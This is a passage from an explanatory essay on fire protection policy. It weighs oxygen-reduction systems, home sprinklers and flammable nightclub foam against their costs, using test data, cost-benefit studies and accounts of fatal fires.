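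In the German test, from the insurers' testing body VdS, a technician holds an acetylene torch to a sample for 180 seconds in a room with reduced oxygen, then takes the torch away. If the sample keeps burning for another 60 seconds, it fails, and the oxygen has to be lower.

FM Global, an American property insurer with its own fire laboratory, measured the limit differently. It exposed solid samples to radiant heat, to imitate the heat from other burning objects, but tested liquids without it.

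| Material | German ignition threshold (% oxygen) | FM Global's small-scale limit (% oxygen) |
|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene, low density | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Acrylic (PMMA) | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Corrugated cardboard | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| Ethanol | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| Methanol | 11.0 | 11.6 |

The two methods give nearly the same results for the liquids, where neither added radiant heat, but differ by 2 to 5 points for the solids. Most of that gap therefore probably comes from the added heat, so which column to use depends on whether something else in the room might already be burning.

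Nilsson and Van Hees tried the torch test in ordinary air, with 21% oxygen. Standard particleboard passed four times out of five, even though it burns in ordinary air. The torch flame was so fast and narrow that it cut a hole through some of the boards and blew away flames that might have spread across them. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that particleboard is safe at 17% oxygen, the German threshold for wood. Other researchers had kept wood burning at 13.1% by arranging pieces so that they heated each other.

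### Fires in racks and boxes

Goods in a warehouse stand close together, so burning surfaces on either side of a narrow gap heat each other. Zhou and Xin (2018), in *Evaluation of Oxygen Reduction System (ORS) in Large-Scale Fire Tests*, reproduced this for FM Global. They stacked goods two tiers high in an enclosure, set the oxygen level and pushed a 33-kilowatt gas burner into the gap between the stacks. The burner had its own air supply, so, like an electric arc, it gave off heat at any oxygen level. From 35 tests, they estimated the oxygen level at which a fire had a 5% chance of spreading.

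| Goods | Burner left on | Burner turned off after the fire took hold |
|---|---|---|
| In cardboard boxes | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| Exposed plastic | 13.0% | 14.7% |

The German method gives a design level of 14.0% for cardboard, close to the result with the burner off but far above the result with it on. So the German level may be roughly adequate against a brief ignition source, such as a dropped match, but not against one that persists. How long the source lasts also affects whether the fire keeps burning once the source is gone. In a test at 13.6% oxygen, Zhou and Xin turned the burner off after 55 seconds, and the flames vanished within four seconds. At 13.0%, after 210 seconds with the burner on, a large fire was still burning two minutes later.

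A burner that runs for minutes is a severe test, and an insurer that pays for warehouse fires has reason to prefer one. But arson, welding and electrical faults can supply heat for that long. The tests also show that low-oxygen air slows a fire's growth at oxygen levels above the limits, which can give firefighters more time even when it does not prevent the fire. By Zhou and Xin's growth rates, a fire in boxed goods doubled in size about every 5 seconds at 17.4% oxygen, every 8 seconds at 15% and every 23 seconds at 11.4%.

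The same laboratory later tested frozen meals and the plastic bins used in automated warehouses. Kostka (2024), in *Large-Scale Testing of Oxygen Reduction Systems for ASRS and Frozen Food Applications*, recommended 14.5% oxygen for bins that are empty or hold nothing combustible, 13% if they hold exposed plastic and 11% if they hold cardboard boxes. A system can therefore become inadequate if the customer changes what is in the bins.

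For frozen food, the recommended oxygen level was 12.5%. The cold helped, and most of a meal taken from beside the burner was still frozen after the test. But the fire spread over the outside of the cardboard boxes, which released ordinary air as they burned through and raised the oxygen level in the enclosure by about one percentage point. The 2019 standard had already warned that its test might not suit goods that contain a lot of air, such as toilet paper and bales of clothing.

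Another weakness is smouldering, a slow, flameless burn that needs much less oxygen than a flame does. ISO accepts that low-oxygen systems can neither prevent nor detect it, and gives the example of an overheated cable. Fires short of oxygen also produce more soot and carbon monoxide, which are bad for electronics and for anyone nearby. A room with low-oxygen air therefore still needs sensitive smoke detectors.

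### Paying for nitrogen

The equipment is similar to the systems that protect airliner fuel tanks, but a compressor supplies the air. Some generators also use a bed of absorbent material instead of membranes. Pipes carry the nitrogen-rich gas into the room, and sensors control the supply. Unlike an airliner, which needs the gas only in flight, a building needs it all year because fresh air is always leaking in.

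At a steady oxygen level, the oxygen entering with the leaks and the supply must equal the oxygen leaving. If L is the leakage of fresh air, x the target share of oxygen and s the share in the supplied gas, the supply needed is

S = L × (0.209 − x) / (x − s)

Suppose a warehouse with a floor of 5,000 square metres and a height of 10 metres leaks 500 cubic metres of air an hour. That is very airtight, since the building's own volume of fresh air would take more than four days to leak in. If the supplied gas contains 5% oxygen and the target is 15%, S is 500 × 0.059 / 0.10, or 295 cubic metres an hour. The table uses assumed values of 0.25 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre for the generator and $0.15 per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Both vary widely in real systems.

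| Target oxygen | Supply (cubic metres an hour) | Electricity a year (kilowatt-hours) | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 163 | 356,000 | $53,000 |
| 15% | 295 | 646,000 | $97,000 |
| 13% | 494 | 1,081,000 | $162,000 |
| 11% | 825 | 1,807,000 | $271,000 |

The cost rises steeply as the target oxygen level falls, so an owner's bill depends on which of the disputed thresholds they follow. An owner who follows FM's figure for boxed goods pays almost three times as much for electricity as one who aims for 15%.

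Sprinklers use almost no electricity until there is a fire. If they cost $50 a square metre to install, also an assumed figure, sprinklers for this warehouse would cost $250,000. That is less than the cost of three years' electricity to keep the air at 15% oxygen, or one year's at 11%. The owner of a low-oxygen system would also have to pay for a nitrogen generator and for sealing the walls. Both systems need regular inspection. The comparison changes if the contents are very valuable or water would ruin them, because sprinklers act only after a fire has started. It also changes in a very tall warehouse, which may need a sprinkler above nearly every pallet at every level.

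Leakage affects the electricity bill as much as the oxygen target does. Suppose the warehouse has a loading door three metres square, and air blows in through half of it at half a metre a second. Opening the door for four minutes in every hour would double the leakage and the electricity bill. A busy loading dock would make the system far too expensive without an airlock. An old building with gaps around its windows and pipes would have the same problem all the time.

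In an airtight building, protection fades slowly if the generator breaks down. In the example, the oxygen would take about 41 hours to rise from 15% to 17%. Because the system is always running, it also cannot fail to switch on in a fire. But Nilsson and Van Hees found little information on how often these systems break down, and no case in which one had been tested by a real fire.

GCCA, the trade body for cold stores, lists the equipment's space and energy needs among the drawbacks of low-oxygen air. An expert quoted in its *Fighting Fire* (2024) thought a cold store could easily meet the technical requirements, but said the method is "still a niche".

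### Is the air safe to work in?

American workplace rules are an obvious barrier. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) treats air with less than 19.5% oxygen as oxygen-deficient. Its shipyard rule, which Zhou and Xin cite, forbids employees to enter a space with such air, and its general rule on breathing apparatus uses the same threshold. Sweden requires breathing apparatus in confined spaces below 18% oxygen.

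These limits make sense for a ship's hold or a storage tank, where a reading of 19% means that something is using up or displacing the oxygen and the level may still be falling. They suit a monitored room less well because they are based on the percentage of oxygen in the air rather than the oxygen's pressure. Office workers in Denver, at 1,600 metres, need no masks, although they breathe oxygen at about the same pressure as someone in 17% oxygen at sea level. ISO says that rules for unventilated confined spaces do not necessarily apply to rooms where a system controls and monitors the air.

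Germany has rules written for the purpose. DGUV's *Working in oxygen-reduced atmospheres* (2013), from the country's statutory accident insurers, sorts rooms by oxygen level.

| Oxygen | What employees need |
|---|---|
| 17% or more | Training |
| 15% to just under 17% | Instruction, medical examinations and a half-hour break outside after four hours |
| 13% to just under 15% | The same, with the break after two hours |
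| Under 13% | Breathing apparatus and an individual risk assessment |

DGUV also forbids permanent workstations in any of these rooms, which rules out offices even at 17%.

The medical evidence broadly supports these limits. Nilsson and Van Hees, who are fire engineers, not doctors, summarise three medical papers. Two found that healthy people could spend limited periods at 13% oxygen without a health risk, and the third put the safe level at 14.5% for people without severe illness. Mood, thinking and coordination may suffer slightly. Mountain sickness is common at the equivalent altitudes, though the full illness is rare in stays of less than six hours. There is little evidence on people doing heavy work or those with heart, lung or blood disease. DGUV tells employers to expect physical performance to fall by about 10% for every 2 percentage points of oxygen below 17.4%, or roughly 12% at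 15% oxygen.

Supporters often compare low-oxygen rooms to airliner cabins, where the oxygen pressure is equivalent to about 15.5% oxygen at sea level. CFPA Europe's *Permanent oxygen reduction provides effective fire protection* (2016) makes this comparison and adds that Tour de France cyclists race in even thinner air on Alpe d'Huez, but it gives the altitude as 3,300 metres when the race finishes at about 1,850 metres. Professional cyclists are also not representative of warehouse staff. The cabin is a better comparison, but passengers mostly sit still, and few fly every working day.

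*FIREPASS*, a conference paper by Kotliar and Currin from a company selling the technology, described air with 10 to 12% oxygen, meant for putting out a fire, as fresh and breathable. But a table that Nilsson and Van Hees reproduce gives a maximum exposure of 20 minutes at 10 to 11%, with giddiness and disorientation. SAFTENG's *Oxygen Reduction Systems (Global FM Data Sheet)*, an American safety practitioner's commentary, calls using the method in public spaces "insane" because people respond so badly to alarms. That criticism is fair for a room full of visitors, but too harsh for a staffed archive at 15% oxygen where everyone has been trained.

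A more suitable American rule would probably lead to some more installations, but Europe's experience suggests that the increase would be limited. Denmark's workplace authority told CFPA Europe that it had no objection in principle to low-oxygen air if employers followed the German precautions. By then, Germany, Britain, Spain, Switzerland and Norway already had low-oxygen stores and server rooms, but the technology was still a specialised product in all five countries. Relaxing the American limit to 15% or even 13% oxygen would also not let people work unprotected at the 11 to 12.5% that FM's tests support for boxed goods and frozen food.

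### Patents and late standards

Patents explain little about why so few customers wanted low-oxygen air. Kotliar and Currin list five American patents from the early 2000s, and patents can raise prices and discourage competitors. But these did not keep the technology off the market. A rival system, OxyReduct, was protecting a large American freezer by 2018, probably before the earliest of the patents expired, though its supplier may have paid for a licence.

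Late standards are a better explanation. An insurer or building official who has to approve an unusual system wants a standard to check it against. Germany published guidelines in 2007, by some accounts more than a decade after the first installations, and Britain followed with a specification in 2011. A European standard came out in 2017 and an ISO standard in 2019. In the United States, FM Approvals' *New Standard* (2022) dates FM's certification standard to September 2021. BSI, the British standards body, points out that even with a common European standard, national laws still limit who may enter these rooms and for how long.

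Earlier standards might have spread low-oxygen air faster, but they would also have spread the thresholds from the torch test, which are now under review. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint revision of the European and international standards, with new fire tests and ignition thresholds. ISO lists its 2019 standard as due for revision.

The replacement test is not settled either. Efectis, a Dutch fire laboratory, has tested stored goods under an Austrian guideline in a room of about 100 cubic metres. Åström, Nilsson and van Hees (2025), in *Development and evaluation of intermediate-scale testing for oxygen reduction systems*, have begun work on a test of intermediate size, because small tests may not represent a real warehouse and large ones use a lot of nitrogen and material. A cautious buyer has a good reason to wait for the results, since lowering the oxygen level by another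 two percentage points could raise the electricity bill by more than half.

### Which buildings suit it?

Low-oxygen air is unsuitable for homes, schools, hospitals and ordinary offices because people open doors and windows, stay for long periods and cannot all have a medical examination first. Busy warehouses with staff in the aisles and lorries at the doors are poor candidates too. Allianz Commercial's *Tech Talk 11* (2018) noted that suppliers and clients often promote low-oxygen systems as an alternative to sprinklers. Zhou and Xin concluded that the systems are not a general replacement for sprinklers but can work in well-sealed, unoccupied rooms. Nilsson and Van Hees likewise rejected 15% oxygen as a substitute for an extinguishing system.

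Archives, museum stores and server rooms are better candidates for low-oxygen air. They are small, easy to seal and often empty, and a small fire or the water used to put it out could do great damage. Keeping the air there at 15% oxygen makes sense as an extra precaution, alongside smoke detectors and some means of putting out a fire.

The Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had an unusual reason to choose low-oxygen air. New rules required more protection against a fire spreading between backup systems in the same room. The plant first considered extinguishing gas, but that would have involved complicated work around sensitive equipment and a possible danger to staff. Its engineers had a laboratory use a torch to test spare relays, cables and circuit boards, assembled as they would be in the real rooms. The risk of a fire spreading fell when oxygen was below 17%, and the engineers chose 15%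 to leave a margin. They also sealed doors and the gaps where cables and pipes pass through walls.

Employees usually spend only 5 to 15 minutes in these rooms, so the plant asked for an exemption from the Swedish rule on breathing apparatus. The authority allowed oxygen levels as low as 14.5%, but required medical examinations and limited work to three two-hour shifts a day and 24 hours a week. It excluded smokers, minors and pregnant women. Testing the parts as an assembly addressed one criticism of the torch method, but not the criticism of the torch itself. Nilsson and Van Hees called 15% oxygen a borderline case for a nuclear plant and thought other fire protection might also be needed.

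The case for low-oxygen air is strongest in automated freezers, which are already well sealed and where machines do most of the work. Sprinklers are also least suitable there, because water would freeze in the pipes. Owners who install them have to use pipes that stay dry until a fire, which Kostka describes as more expensive, more complex and less reliable, and they must limit rack height. A supplier's presentation to SFPE, the Society of Fire Protection Engineers, describes a low-oxygen freezer in Tacoma with room for 103,000 pallets. Building high cut its footprint by about three-quarters. When the first phase opened in 2018, it was only the second tall freezer of its kind in the United States.

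If inertia is keeping low-oxygen air out of buildings that could use it, those buildings are most likely tall freezers. But their owners also have to weigh fire protection against access for repairs. At 15% oxygen, a mechanic can walk in to free a jammed crane, but FM's tests suggest that a fire in the packaging could spread. At the 12.5% that Kostka recommends, either the mechanic needs breathing apparatus or the owner has to let in fresh air and lose the fire protection until the repair is done.

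## Why do buildings still lack sprinklers and safe linings?

Low-oxygen air has not yet been shown to work in a real fire, but Americans have used automatic sprinklers since 1874, according to the North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal's *Did you know…*. Most American houses still don't have them. *Public opinion concerning residential sprinkler systems for 1- and 2-family homes* (Frattaroli, Pollack and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that 2% of one- and two-family homes have sprinklers, compared with 32% of homes in buildings with more than 49 units. Some nightclub owners have also kept lining their ceilings with plastic foam that burns in seconds, about a century after the dangers of flammable interiors became clear.

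### How often do sprinklers work?

A sprinkler head is a closed nozzle on a water pipe. In a typical home system, the seal breaks when a fire heats it to about 68°C, and water sprays out. Smoke does not open the head, and one open head does not set off the others.

The best figures on sprinkler performance come from a 2024 report by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American body that writes fire standards. Bieber summarises the report for the German testing body VdS in *NFPA sprinkler statistics*. Between 2017 and 2021, sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to trigger them and controlled the fire in 97% of those cases, an overall success rate of 89%. In 85% of home fires, only one sprinkler head opened.

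Most sprinkler failures had little to do with the technology. In 61% of the cases where sprinklers should have operated but didn't, somebody had turned the system off. This happened in about one in twenty of the fires large enough to set off sprinklers. When sprinklers operated but didn't control the fire, it was usually because the water did not reach the flames or there was too little of it. Bieber gives the example of a hotel that fills a storeroom meant for chairs with foam mattresses, which burn far more fiercely than the system's designer had allowed for.

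Fears of water damage also seem exaggerated. Frattaroli and colleagues surveyed 976 owners of homes with sprinklers, and about 1% reported that a malfunction or an electrical short had set the system off.

### Comparing homes with and without them

In American homes with sprinklers, 0.9 people died per 1,000 reported fires, compared with 8.3 in homes with no automatic extinguishing system. NFPA Journal (2024) notes that the 89% lower death rate already accounts for sprinkler failures, because it includes fires in which the system did not operate. Injuries were 31% lower in homes with sprinklers, and average property loss was 55% lower.

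The National Fire Sprinkler Association, an industry group, reports a more favorable figure in *Maryland leads by example* (2025). It found 92.6% fewer deaths, but only in homes where sprinklers "were present, activated, and effective". This excludes homes where sprinklers were installed but failed, so it doesn't measure the overall benefit of installing them. The figure also rests on two deaths, and a third would have reduced it to about 89%.

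Sprinklers do little for someone whose clothes are already burning or who cannot move away from a small fire. Across all building types, 76% of deaths in buildings with sprinklers came from fires that never left the room where they started, compared with 18% of deaths in buildings without any automatic system.

The simple comparison has a more serious weakness, because homes with sprinklers differ from other homes in other ways. In the survey by Frattaroli and colleagues, homes with sprinklers were built in 1990 on average, and other homes in 1970. Homes with sprinklers were also larger, and their owners were younger and better educated. These differences would tend to reduce deaths even without sprinklers, although these households were also more likely to include someone with a disability.

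The NFPA found no less property damage in warehouses and factories with sprinklers than in those without, probably because owners install sprinklers where they expect the worst fires. This would make sprinklers look less effective than they are.

Butry, an economist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tried to correct for such differences in *Comparing the Performance of Residential Fire Sprinklers with Other Life Safety Technologies*. He matched fires in homes with sprinklers to fires in similar homes without them, allowing for the type of smoke alarm and the housing and incomes of the neighbourhood. The benefit was about as large as in the national figures. Matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded, such as how careful the residents are, but it makes it unlikely that richer neighbourhoods and newer houses explain most of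 the gap. Canadian figures also show a benefit, though a smaller one. *Fire Fighting in Canada*, a trade magazine, reports 0.9 deaths per 1,000 fires in single-family homes with sprinklers, 73% lower than the 3.3 in those without.

Sprinklers almost certainly save lives in a fire, but whether they are worth installing in a particular house also depends on how likely the house is to burn and how much they cost.

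### The calculation of 2007

A federal study in 1984 found that home sprinklers cost more than they were worth. A 2007 NIST study by Butry, Brown and Fuller, *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems*, reached the opposite conclusion, mainly because a cheaper design had appeared. The new system used plastic tubing and shared the house's cold-water pipes. It needed no valve to separate the two supplies, so owners could inspect it themselves.

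The study compared new houses that had smoke alarms and sprinklers with houses that had only smoke alarms. The largest benefit, preventing deaths, came from multiplying four numbers:

- the chance of a fire in a given year, 0.36%
- deaths per fire in homes with only smoke alarms, 0.0082
- the share of deaths that sprinklers prevent, 100%
- the value of a prevented fatality, $7.94 million

With unrounded inputs, the result is $237 a year. Over 30 years, with future benefits discounted at 4.8% a year, this yearly benefit is worth $3,726 today. An assumed 8% cut in home insurance premiums added $948, and fewer injuries and less damage added $320.

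| | Two-storey house, 3,338 sq ft | Townhouse, 2,257 sq ft | Bungalow, 1,171 sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $4,994 | $4,994 | $4,994 |
| Cost of installation | $2,075 | $1,895 | $829 |
| Net benefit | $2,919 | $3,099 | $4,166 |

Nobody died in the recorded fires in homes with sprinklers between 2002 and 2005, but there were so few such fires that this is only weak support for assuming sprinklers prevent every death. Fire departments reported 143 in 2005, and the study's national estimates imply about 360 over the four years. At the usual death rate, 360 fires would kill about three people, but about one time in twenty they would kill nobody by chance.

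Butry and colleagues knew this and tested what would happen if sprinklers prevented as few as 67% of deaths. In 10,000 simulations the net benefit never fell below $704, but the simulations did not vary the value of a life, the insurance discount or the installation cost. In *The Economics of Residential Fire Sprinklers*, Butry (2014) concluded more cautiously that the benefits exceed the costs when the value placed on a life is high and the discount rate is low.

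Whether sprinklers are worth their cost depends heavily on local conditions. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems* (2025), a draft by the Las Vegas consultancy Applied Analysis, reran the 2007 model for Boulder City, Nevada, where houses catch fire less than a quarter as often as the national average. With local data, a system costing $2,964 produced benefits of only $1,394.

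The consultancy valued the lives saved at zero because no one had died in a house fire in Boulder City for ten years. But the city had only 48 house fires in that time. At the national death rate, that many fires would kill 0.4 people on average, so a decade without a death was the most likely outcome. The sample was too small to show whether sprinklers would save lives, and a similarly small sample had made them look perfect in 2007. When the consultancy used fire and death rates from the surrounding county, the net cost fell to $168, and a cheaper quotation for the work turned it into a net benefit of $425.

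Estimates of the price differ even more than estimates of the risk.

| Who supplied the estimate | Cost per square foot of living space |
|---|---|
| Butry and colleagues, converted to 2025 dollars | $1.00–1.36 |
| Sprinkler installers, Boulder City | $1.21 |
| Home builders, southern Nevada | $1.51 |
| North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal | $1.35–3.66 |
| Home builders, Colorado | about $4.50 |

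The national benefits estimated in the 2007 study come to about $8,100 per house in 2025 dollars. At the Colorado builders' price, sprinklers would then be worth buying only in houses smaller than about 1,800 square feet.

### The builders and the fire services

Builders argue that sprinkler rules apply to the wrong houses. The Colorado Association of Home Builders' *Fire Sprinklers in Single-Family Homes* (2026) counts 54 fatal accidental house fires in the state between 2019 and 2024. Seven were in homes built after 2000, only one of them after 2008. New houses have safer wiring, larger escape windows, and smoke alarms that run on mains power and sound together. The association would rather put working alarms in old houses.

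The best argument against a mandate is that the 2007 study used the death rate for all homes with smoke alarms, many of them old. The builders cite an NFPA figure that people survive 99.59% of fires in homes with hardwired alarms. That implies 4.1 deaths per 1,000 fires, half the rate in the study. If we halve the value of the lives saved and remove the insurance discount, which the builders say barely exists, the benefits fall to about $2,180. This is just above the study's sprinkler cost for its largest house and far below the $12,000 to $17,000 that Colorado builders report paying.

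Some of the association's other arguments are weaker. It calls the extra benefit of sprinklers negligible because they raise the survival rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. But only 0.41% of fires are fatal by its own measure, so an increase of nearly 0.3 points would prevent around 70% of the remaining deaths. The association also doesn't say what share of Colorado's homes are new, so its count of fatal fires can't show how much safer new homes are. New homes also get older, and many of those finished this year will still be standing in 2080, with ageing wiring and perhaps alarms that no longer work.

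The association also cites Maryland, where fire deaths rose from 54 in 2012, when it says the state's sprinkler mandate took effect, to 73 in 2024. Those totals include deaths in older homes, but the mandate applies only to new ones. Testing its effect would require comparing deaths in houses built just before and just after it began.

Builders also worry about house prices. Their national association, NAHB, said that each extra $1,000 priced 240,000 buyers out of a new home (Insurance Journal, 2005). The NFPA replied that sprinklers added only 1 to 2% to construction costs. The Colorado builders add that families who cannot afford a new house stay in an older and more dangerous one. That could happen, but they do not estimate how many deaths it would cause. The effect would be small if sprinklers cost $3,000 and much larger at $15,000.

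The North Carolina fire marshal's office, by contrast, warns that today's lightweight building materials and flooring burn faster and contain synthetics that give off deadly smoke, and that a home fire can become deadly in two minutes. An alarm is of limited use to people who need longer than that to get out. Sprinklers also protect firefighters, who suffered 48% fewer injuries per fire in homes that had them. The U.S. Fire Administration, which paid for the 2007 study, supported requiring sprinklers in all new homes.

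HFSC (2026), a coalition that promotes home sprinklers, notes that American home fires have fallen by 56% since 1980 while the death rate has risen by 44%. If that rate means deaths per fire, the number of deaths has still fallen by more than a third, because there are far fewer fires.

On this evidence, I think sprinklers are good value in small new houses where installers can connect them cheaply to the water supply, and doubtful value at Colorado prices. They would do more good in older houses, where most fire deaths occur, but no cheap system exists for those houses, and the 2007 study did not consider retrofits.

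### A model code that states refused

The NFPA published its standard for home sprinklers in 1975. During the 1980s, model codes began to require sprinklers in new apartment buildings, but not in houses. So fire officials campaigned town by town, and more than 400 local governments eventually passed their own sprinkler rules for new houses.

In 2009 the International Residential Code, a model code for houses, added a requirement for sprinklers in all new one- and two-family homes, effective January 2011. Supporters of the change had cited the new economic research. California, Maryland and the District of Columbia adopted the requirement. By December 2014, according to Frattaroli and colleagues, 14 states had prohibited such a requirement.

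Prohibiting a sprinkler requirement goes further than leaving it out of the state code, because a prohibition can stop building officials from adding the requirement later. Claims Journal's *Florida Lawmakers Block Sprinkler Mandate for New Homes* (2010) reports that a Florida House committee voted unanimously for such a bill. One member said that struggling homeowners did not need another burden. The vote came soon after the housing crash, when builders and buyers had little money to spare and legislators were unlikely to welcome anything that raised prices.

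The dispute over sprinkler mandates continues. In 2025 the National Fire Sprinkler Association opposed a bill in Maine that would have overridden the sprinkler rules of 23 communities. *Residential Fire Sprinkler Mandate*, a page from the builders' group LIBI, reports that New York's code council considered a mandate and dropped it, though builders there must still tell buyers what sprinklers cost and what they do. NAHB's *Fire Sprinklers* says most states have defeated the mandate.

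The 1984 study makes the 34 years between the home standard and the model code look less like neglect, because for much of that time the government's own economists thought home sprinklers were not worth their cost. Since 2009 the main obstacle has been political, and many homeowners agree with the builders. In the survey, 19% of owners without sprinklers supported requiring them in new homes. Among owners with sprinklers, 75% would want them again, but only 48% supported a requirement.

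By contrast, the Welsh assembly passed a law in 2011 requiring sprinklers in all new homes. The Welsh Government (2018) went ahead although its own study found a stronger economic case for care homes and student halls than for ordinary houses. Readers of IFSEC Global, a fire and security news site, objected that the rule left out existing high-risk buildings, such as shared houses and social housing.

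Germany's drinking-water standard makes sprinklers more expensive. It puts water from sprinkler pipes in the same class as water that may carry disease, so connecting a system to the mains is almost impossible, according to Bieber. Owners therefore have to buy a tank and a pump, and cannot use the shared pipes that made the American system cheap.

Any rule limited to new houses also works slowly. The United States had about 85 million single-family houses in 2005 and was gaining roughly a million a year, so even a national mandate that everyone obeyed would have taken about ten years to reach a tenth of them. Legislators exempt existing buildings because retrofits cost more and these buildings already have owners who can object, but most of the risk stays in them for decades.

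### Foam on the ceiling

The Iroquois Theatre fire of 1903 and the Triangle factory fire of 1911 helped to teach officials that the inside of a building must resist fire as well as its structure, as The Roots of Progress recounts. Acoustic foam undoes that work. It is a soft plastic that absorbs sound, and unless it has been treated, a small flame can spread across it within seconds and fill a room with poisonous smoke. (It should not be confused with the foam that firefighters spray, or with the kind that protects fuel tanks.)

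The owners of the Station, a nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, put up polyurethane foam around the stage after neighbours complained about noise. On 20 February 2003 a band's fireworks set the foam alight, and 100 people died. When NIST rebuilt the stage area in its laboratory and burned it, conditions became deadly in about 90 seconds. In the same test with sprinklers, the fire stayed under control and people could have survived.

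The Station nightclub had flammable foam on its walls and no sprinklers, for different reasons. The fire code already prohibited such flammable linings, but the local inspector visited after the foam was installed and never cited it. Sprinklers were not compulsory, and the model codes of the time would not have required them in an existing club of that size. Rhode Island later ended many of its exemptions for old buildings. Sparing an old building the expense of sprinklers can be reasonable if its walls and ceiling do not burn, but then someone has to check them.

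Almost ten years later, on 27 January 2013, a musician at the Kiss nightclub in Santa Maria, Brazil, lit a flare meant for outdoor use. It ignited acoustic foam above the stage, and 242 people died, many of them poisoned by the smoke. The Kiss had also installed its foam because of noise complaints. The club was still open although its fire permit had expired the previous August. The police inquiry blamed the flare, the foam, overcrowding and the lack of exits. Brazil later passed a national fire safety law for such venues, but the authorities could have closed the Kiss under the existing permit system.

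The third fire broke out at Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, in the early hours of 1 January 2026. Sparklers appear to have ignited foam on the basement ceiling. The fire killed 41 people, according to RTL's *Ce ne sera plus jamais un bar* (2026), and injured another 115, according to Williams's *The municipality of Crans-Montana knew about the fire danger at the Constellation* (2026).

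The criminal investigation is still under way, but the evidence so far points to poor enforcement. Corriere del Ticino's *Constellation, nessun vero controllo prima dell’inaugurazione del 2015* (2026) reports the testimony of a former safety officer for Chermignon, the village then responsible for the bar. The officer said that nobody made a full check before the bar opened in 2015 and that nobody ever inspected the basement. The municipality admitted soon after the fire that it had carried out no periodic inspections since 2019.

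Williams cites a report in the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* that the municipality's construction manager warned of the foam's danger in an internal e-mail, written sometime between 2017 and 2024. The e-mail was not in the investigation's files when the newspaper revealed it. If the e-mail is genuine, the municipality had identified the hazard and failed to act on it.

The owners, Jacques and Jessica Moretti, knew that sparklers were dangerous. Le News' *Crans-Montana fire* (2026) describes messages they sent to staff in late 2019. Jacques told employees not to give guests sparklers, because one falling on the floor or a sofa would set the bar on fire. A month later, Jessica allowed guests to have them if staff stayed until the sparklers went out, and warned that holding one near the ceiling foam could burn the place down.

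Lawyers for victims' families say the messages prove that the Morettis understood the risk and accepted it. They want prosecutors to charge the couple with intentional homicide, which under Swiss law can cover someone who foresees a death and accepts that it may happen. The maximum sentence would be 20 years, compared with less than five for the current charges. The defence, which gave prosecutors the messages, says they show responsible managers telling staff how to prevent a fire. It also argues that knowing about a fire hazard is not the same as accepting that people will die.

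Whatever the court decides about intent, the instructions were a poor substitute for removing the foam, because they depended on every employee watching every sparkler in a crowded bar for years. Tanker owners had relied on the same kind of care when they told crews to avoid sparks in tanks full of vapour. The Morettis could have taken down the foam or stopped using sparklers, and either would have been much simpler than filling a ship's tanks with inert gas.

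## Did the fixes fail the cost-benefit test, and was the test sound?

Removing foam from a nightclub ceiling costs so little that the case for it is clear without a formal cost-benefit analysis. Protecting 5,000 airliners costs about a billion dollars, and American agencies have to weigh a sum like that against the harm a rule would prevent. The FAA adopted its 2008 fuel tank rule even though it found that the costs exceeded the benefits by $355 million.

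### What an agency has to show

American presidents created the cost-benefit requirement by executive order. The Air Current traces it to 1978, when Jimmy Carter told agencies not to impose unnecessary burdens on the economy. In 1981 Ronald Reagan required a rule's benefits to exceed its costs. Bill Clinton's 1993 order, which applied in 2008, loosened this by requiring a "reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. An agency can argue that they do even when the benefits are worth less in dollars than the costs.

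The U.S. Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, requires an economic analysis of every rule, whatever its cost, according to the department's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*. The NTSB can recommend any measure without such an analysis.

Most of the benefit of a safety rule usually comes from preventing deaths, so the agency needs a value for a prevented fatality. The U.S. Department of Transportation defines it as the total amount people would be willing to pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer death. If a measure removes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one death on average. If each person would pay $142 for it, together they would pay $14.2 million. This is the official value for 2025 in the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates each year.

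Economists can estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Waycaster, Matsumura and colleagues (2018), in *Review of Regulatory Emphasis on Transportation Safety in the United States, 2002–2009*, cite a study of deaths at work that put it between $4.7 million and $8.7 million. That range leaves officials a lot of discretion. Gribbin (2008), in *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, reports that the Department of Transportation began with $2.5 million in 1993. The FAA used $3 million when it proposed the fuel tank rule in 2005 and $5.5 million in the final version, while the Environmental Protection Agency was using $7 million. Since 1993 the official value has risen nearly sixfold, while consumer prices have little more than doubled.

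The value of a statistical life is still disputed. The FAA tells its analysts to test their results using values from $7.9 million to $18.5 million. In February 2026 the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance it had issued two years earlier, partly because the guidance seemed to inflate benefits to support the rules the agency wanted.

Agencies also discount future sums, because money invested today will be worth more later. An amount B that arrives in t years has a present value of

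B / (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly discount rate. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, guidance from the White House office that reviews regulations, gives an example at 7%. A cost of $200 million is worth $187 million today if it falls a year from now, and $163 million if it falls in three years.

The FAA discounted deaths in the same way. At 7%, preventing a death in 14 years counts as preventing 0.39 of a death today. If an agency discounted costs but not lives, its calculations would always favor waiting, because the money could earn interest and save more people later.

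### The calculation of 2008

The FAA started from a rate of one explosion for every 100 million hours flown by aircraft with heated centre tanks. It expected the passenger aircraft in its analysis to fly 364 million hours between 2008 and 2042, which gives 3.64 explosions. It assumed that the earlier rule on ignition sources, SFAR 88, would prevent half of them, leaving 1.82. About 0.30 of those would happen to aircraft that did not yet have inerting, so the inerting rule would prevent the other 1.52.

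An explosion in flight would kill 142 people on average. At $5.5 million each, those deaths come to $781 million, and the aircraft and other losses raise the total to $841 million. An explosion on the ground would kill 14 people on average and cost $115 million. The FAA expected 80% of explosions to happen in flight, so the average loss is

0.8 × $841 million + 0.2 × $115 million = $696 million

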